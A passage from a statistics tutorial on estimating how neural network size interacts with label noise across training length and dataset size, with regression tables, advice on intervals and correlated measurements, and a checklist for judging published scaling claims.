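| SPT | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| SPD | −0.8 | −1.3 to −0.3 |

The SP row shows that larger networks are more robust at 50 epochs and 50,000 examples, but the results differ in the other rows, which cover other settings. The next table gives the rise in error from 20% noise.

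| Epochs | Examples | Small network | Large network | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 | 50,000 | 8.0 | 10.0 | +2.0 |
| 50 | 12,500 | 7.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| 200 | 12,500 | 9.0 | 12.6 | +3.6 |

With 50,000 examples, the interaction is zero when T = 1.0/1.5 = 0.67, or about 79 epochs. Noise harms the large network less than the small one in shorter runs and more in longer ones.

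The large network can be the better choice even when noise harms it more. The S row shows that it is 4 points ahead on clean labels at 50 epochs. If this lead is the same at 200 epochs, 20% noise reduces it to 2 points.

Leaving out SPT and SPD would hide most of this. In the full plan, with a middle dataset of 25,000 examples, the average of T is 0.5 and the average of D is −1. A regression with only the SP term would then estimate an interaction of

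−1.0 + 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 = +0.55.

This is an average over opposite effects, and its value depends on which training lengths and dataset sizes the experimenter happened to include.

To get an interval for the interaction at 200 epochs, the experimenter can redefine T as log₂(epochs / 200) and refit the model. The SP row then gives the estimate and its interval. Adding the ends of the intervals in the table would be wrong, because errors in the coefficients are usually correlated.

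This regression should not include the fraction of wrong labels that each model fits, because including it would hold memorization constant and turn the analysis into a fit-matched one. The regression should also exclude the learning rate and weight decay chosen for each size if the question is how well each size can do with tuning.

Measurements at four points in the same run are correlated, so treating all 216 measurements from the reduced plan's 54 final runs as independent would make the intervals too narrow. A random effect for each run accounts for much of this correlation by allowing some runs to be better or worse throughout.

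Linear terms may also fit badly, especially if some networks cross the interpolation threshold within the range tested. To check, the experimenter can give each size and noise rate its own coefficient instead of assuming a linear trend. If the two fits disagree, the plotted curves are more trustworthy than the single interaction coefficient.

### Judging a published claim

Papers often leave out what a reader needs to check them. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and only 17 supplied their scores or trained models. For a claim about model size and label noise, these are the main things to look for:

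- **Clean controls.** The paper should report results on correct labels for every size, and specify whether it measures harm in points or as a ratio.
- **What stayed fixed.** Look for the number of epochs, unique examples and parameters, and work out the compute if the paper does not give it.
- **Training length.** A ranking from one epoch count may reverse at another. Curves or several completed lengths are much stronger evidence.
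- **Tuning.** Check whether each size had its own search, and whether any of the best values lay at the edge of the range.
- **Sizes.** Two sizes cannot show a peak, and adding width is not the same as adding depth.
- **Noise.** The realized noise rate, the type of noise and the quality of the test labels can each change the result.
- **Seeds.** The interaction should be clearly larger than the variation between seeds, with equally many seeds at each size.
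- **Pretraining.** Released language models may differ in data, distillation and instruction tuning as well as size.
- **Scope.** A compute-matched result supports a claim about budgets, and a fit-matched result supports a claim about networks that have memorized equally much. Neither supports a general claim that larger networks are more or less robust.
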